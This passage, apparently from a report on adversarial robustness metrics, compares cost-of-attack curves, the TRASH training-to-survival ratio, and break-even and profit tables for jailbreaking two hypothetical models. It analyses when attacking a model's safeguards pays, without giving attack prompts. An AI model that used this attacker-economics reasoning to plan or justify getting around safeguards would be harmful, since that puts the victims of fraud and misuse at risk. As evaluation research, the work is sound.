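The tester chooses λ and k to match the data. For X, both curves can match the results at $1 and $100 exactly and the result at $10 to within 0.2 percentage points. But the Weibull curve puts the cost of 80% success at about $33 million, and the log-logistic curve puts it at about $690 million. The three measurements can't show which estimate is closer, and both may be far off, for example if a new attack reaches 80% for $200.

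### Dividing training cost by attack cost

The scores so far count only what the attacker spends. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, also count what the developer spends. Their TRASH score (short for "training rate and survival heuristic") is

TRASH = training time per image ÷ expected survival time per image

The survival time is how long an attack has to run before the classifier makes a mistake. A score above 1 means that training on an image takes longer than attacking one, and the recommendation is to discard such a model as broken.

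To estimate survival times, Meyers and colleagues trained image classifiers with many settings on three types of GPU. They attacked 100 images per trial with the fast gradient method, which changes every pixel in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. They then fitted survival models in which each factor, such as the size of the perturbation, lengthens or shortens the time to failure.

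Training time and the number of passes through the training data had no noticeable effect on survival. The classifier's prediction time had about as much effect as the perturbation size. Training on a single image often took longer than attacking one. Meyers and colleagues also point out that the attacks needed only 100 images, while training needed many thousands.

The score depends on answering time, which is a weakness. An attack has to run the classifier, so a slower classifier survives longer even if it makes the same mistakes. In *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)* (2024), the same researchers tested networks with 18 to 152 layers and found that deeper ones survived longer mainly because they answered more slowly. A developer could improve the score by adding a pause before each answer, but an attacker with a copy of the model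 could remove it.

The score also penalises defences that lengthen training. If a defence doubles the survival time but triples the training time, the score rises by half, which counts as worse, even though the model is harder to attack. This is why the ratio fails the lower-curve test. Adversarial training, the most successful method on RobustBench, adds a lot of computation, and the TRASHFIRE experiments left it out because it takes so long.

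The two papers also define training time per image differently. TRASHFIRE divides the total training time by the number of images, while the later paper also divides by the number of passes through them. Suppose a developer trains a model on 48,000 images for 50 passes, which takes 2,400 seconds, and an attack takes 0.01 seconds per image. Training takes 0.05 seconds per image by the first definition, so the score is 5 and the model counts as broken. It takes 0.001 seconds by the second, so the score is 0.1 and the model does not count as broken.

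The ratio also works poorly for unbroken models. Meyers and colleagues count expected survival only up to the latest time in their data. A model that never failed would therefore have a survival time equal to the length of the test, so doubling that length would halve its score.

The ratio may still help a developer decide whether more training is worth paying for. It is little help in predicting whether anyone will attack, because an attacker has no reason to compare the cost of an attack with what the developer spent on training.

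### When an attack pays

An attacker who wants to make money compares the cost of an attack with what it is likely to bring in. An attack pays if

chance of success × value of success > cost

Dividing the cost by the chance of success gives the smallest value at which an attack breaks even. For simplicity, suppose the attacker always spends the whole budget:

| Budget per request | Break-even value for X | Break-even value for Y |
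|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2.50 | $20 |
| $10 | $22 | $33 |
| $100 | $200 | $125 |

Attacking X is profitable when a harmful answer is worth more than $2.50, and attacking Y when it is worth more than $20. These break-even values are 1 divided by the highest success per dollar (0.40 and 0.05), so that score shows how much a harmful answer must be worth for attacks to be profitable. It doesn't show how much an attacker gains when the answer is worth a lot.

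The expected profit is the chance of success times the value, minus the cost. The attacker picks the budget with the highest profit:

| Value of a success | Best attack on X | Best attack on Y |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Spend $1, gain $3 | None pays |
| $100 | Spend $1, gain $39 | Spend $10, gain $20 |
| $1,000 | Spend $10, gain $440 | Spend $100, gain $700 |

X is the more attractive target if a successful attack is worth less than about $257, and Y is the more attractive one above that value. Y is therefore safer against spam, where each message earns very little and the left end of the curve matters. For an attack that could give access to a company's bank account, the right end matters and X is safer.

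The developer needs a second value, the harm to other people, which may be much larger than the attacker's gain. A fraud might earn the attacker $100 and cost its victims $10,000. The developer should decide how much to spend on preventing an attack based on the harm, because the attacker's gain only determines whether the attack is profitable.

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) includes harm in a classifier's robustness score. It uses a table to assign a cost to each kind of mistake, and trains the classifier to resist the high-cost mistakes in particular. Suppose attackers can fool malware detector P on 10% of malicious programs and 40% of harmless ones, and detector Q on 30% and 5%. If the test contains equal numbers of both, Q looks more robust, with an average failure rate of 17.5% against 25% for P. But if letting malware through has a cost of 10 and blocking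 a harmless program has a cost of 1, the average cost per program is 0.7 for P and about 1.5 for Q, so P is the better choice.

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that future work use similar weights for jailbreaks. The weights would be hard to choose because some attackers want revenge or publicity, and nobody can reliably estimate what those are worth in money. For these attackers, a tester could estimate their budget and look up the success rate at that amount.

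If someone spends $58 to find a universal jailbreak and uses it for 100 questions, the search costs 58 cents per question. A high search cost may also fail to deter an attacker with a lot to gain. If a success is worth $1 million, a $14,200 search is worth running if its chance of success is above 1.42%.

Deterrence also depends on what other models are available. The *AI Security Leaderboard* warns that attackers stopped by one model could look for another. If X and Y can both give the answer an attacker wants and a successful attack is worth $100, the attacker will choose X. Making Y more expensive to break would not prevent any attacks until someone also fixes X.
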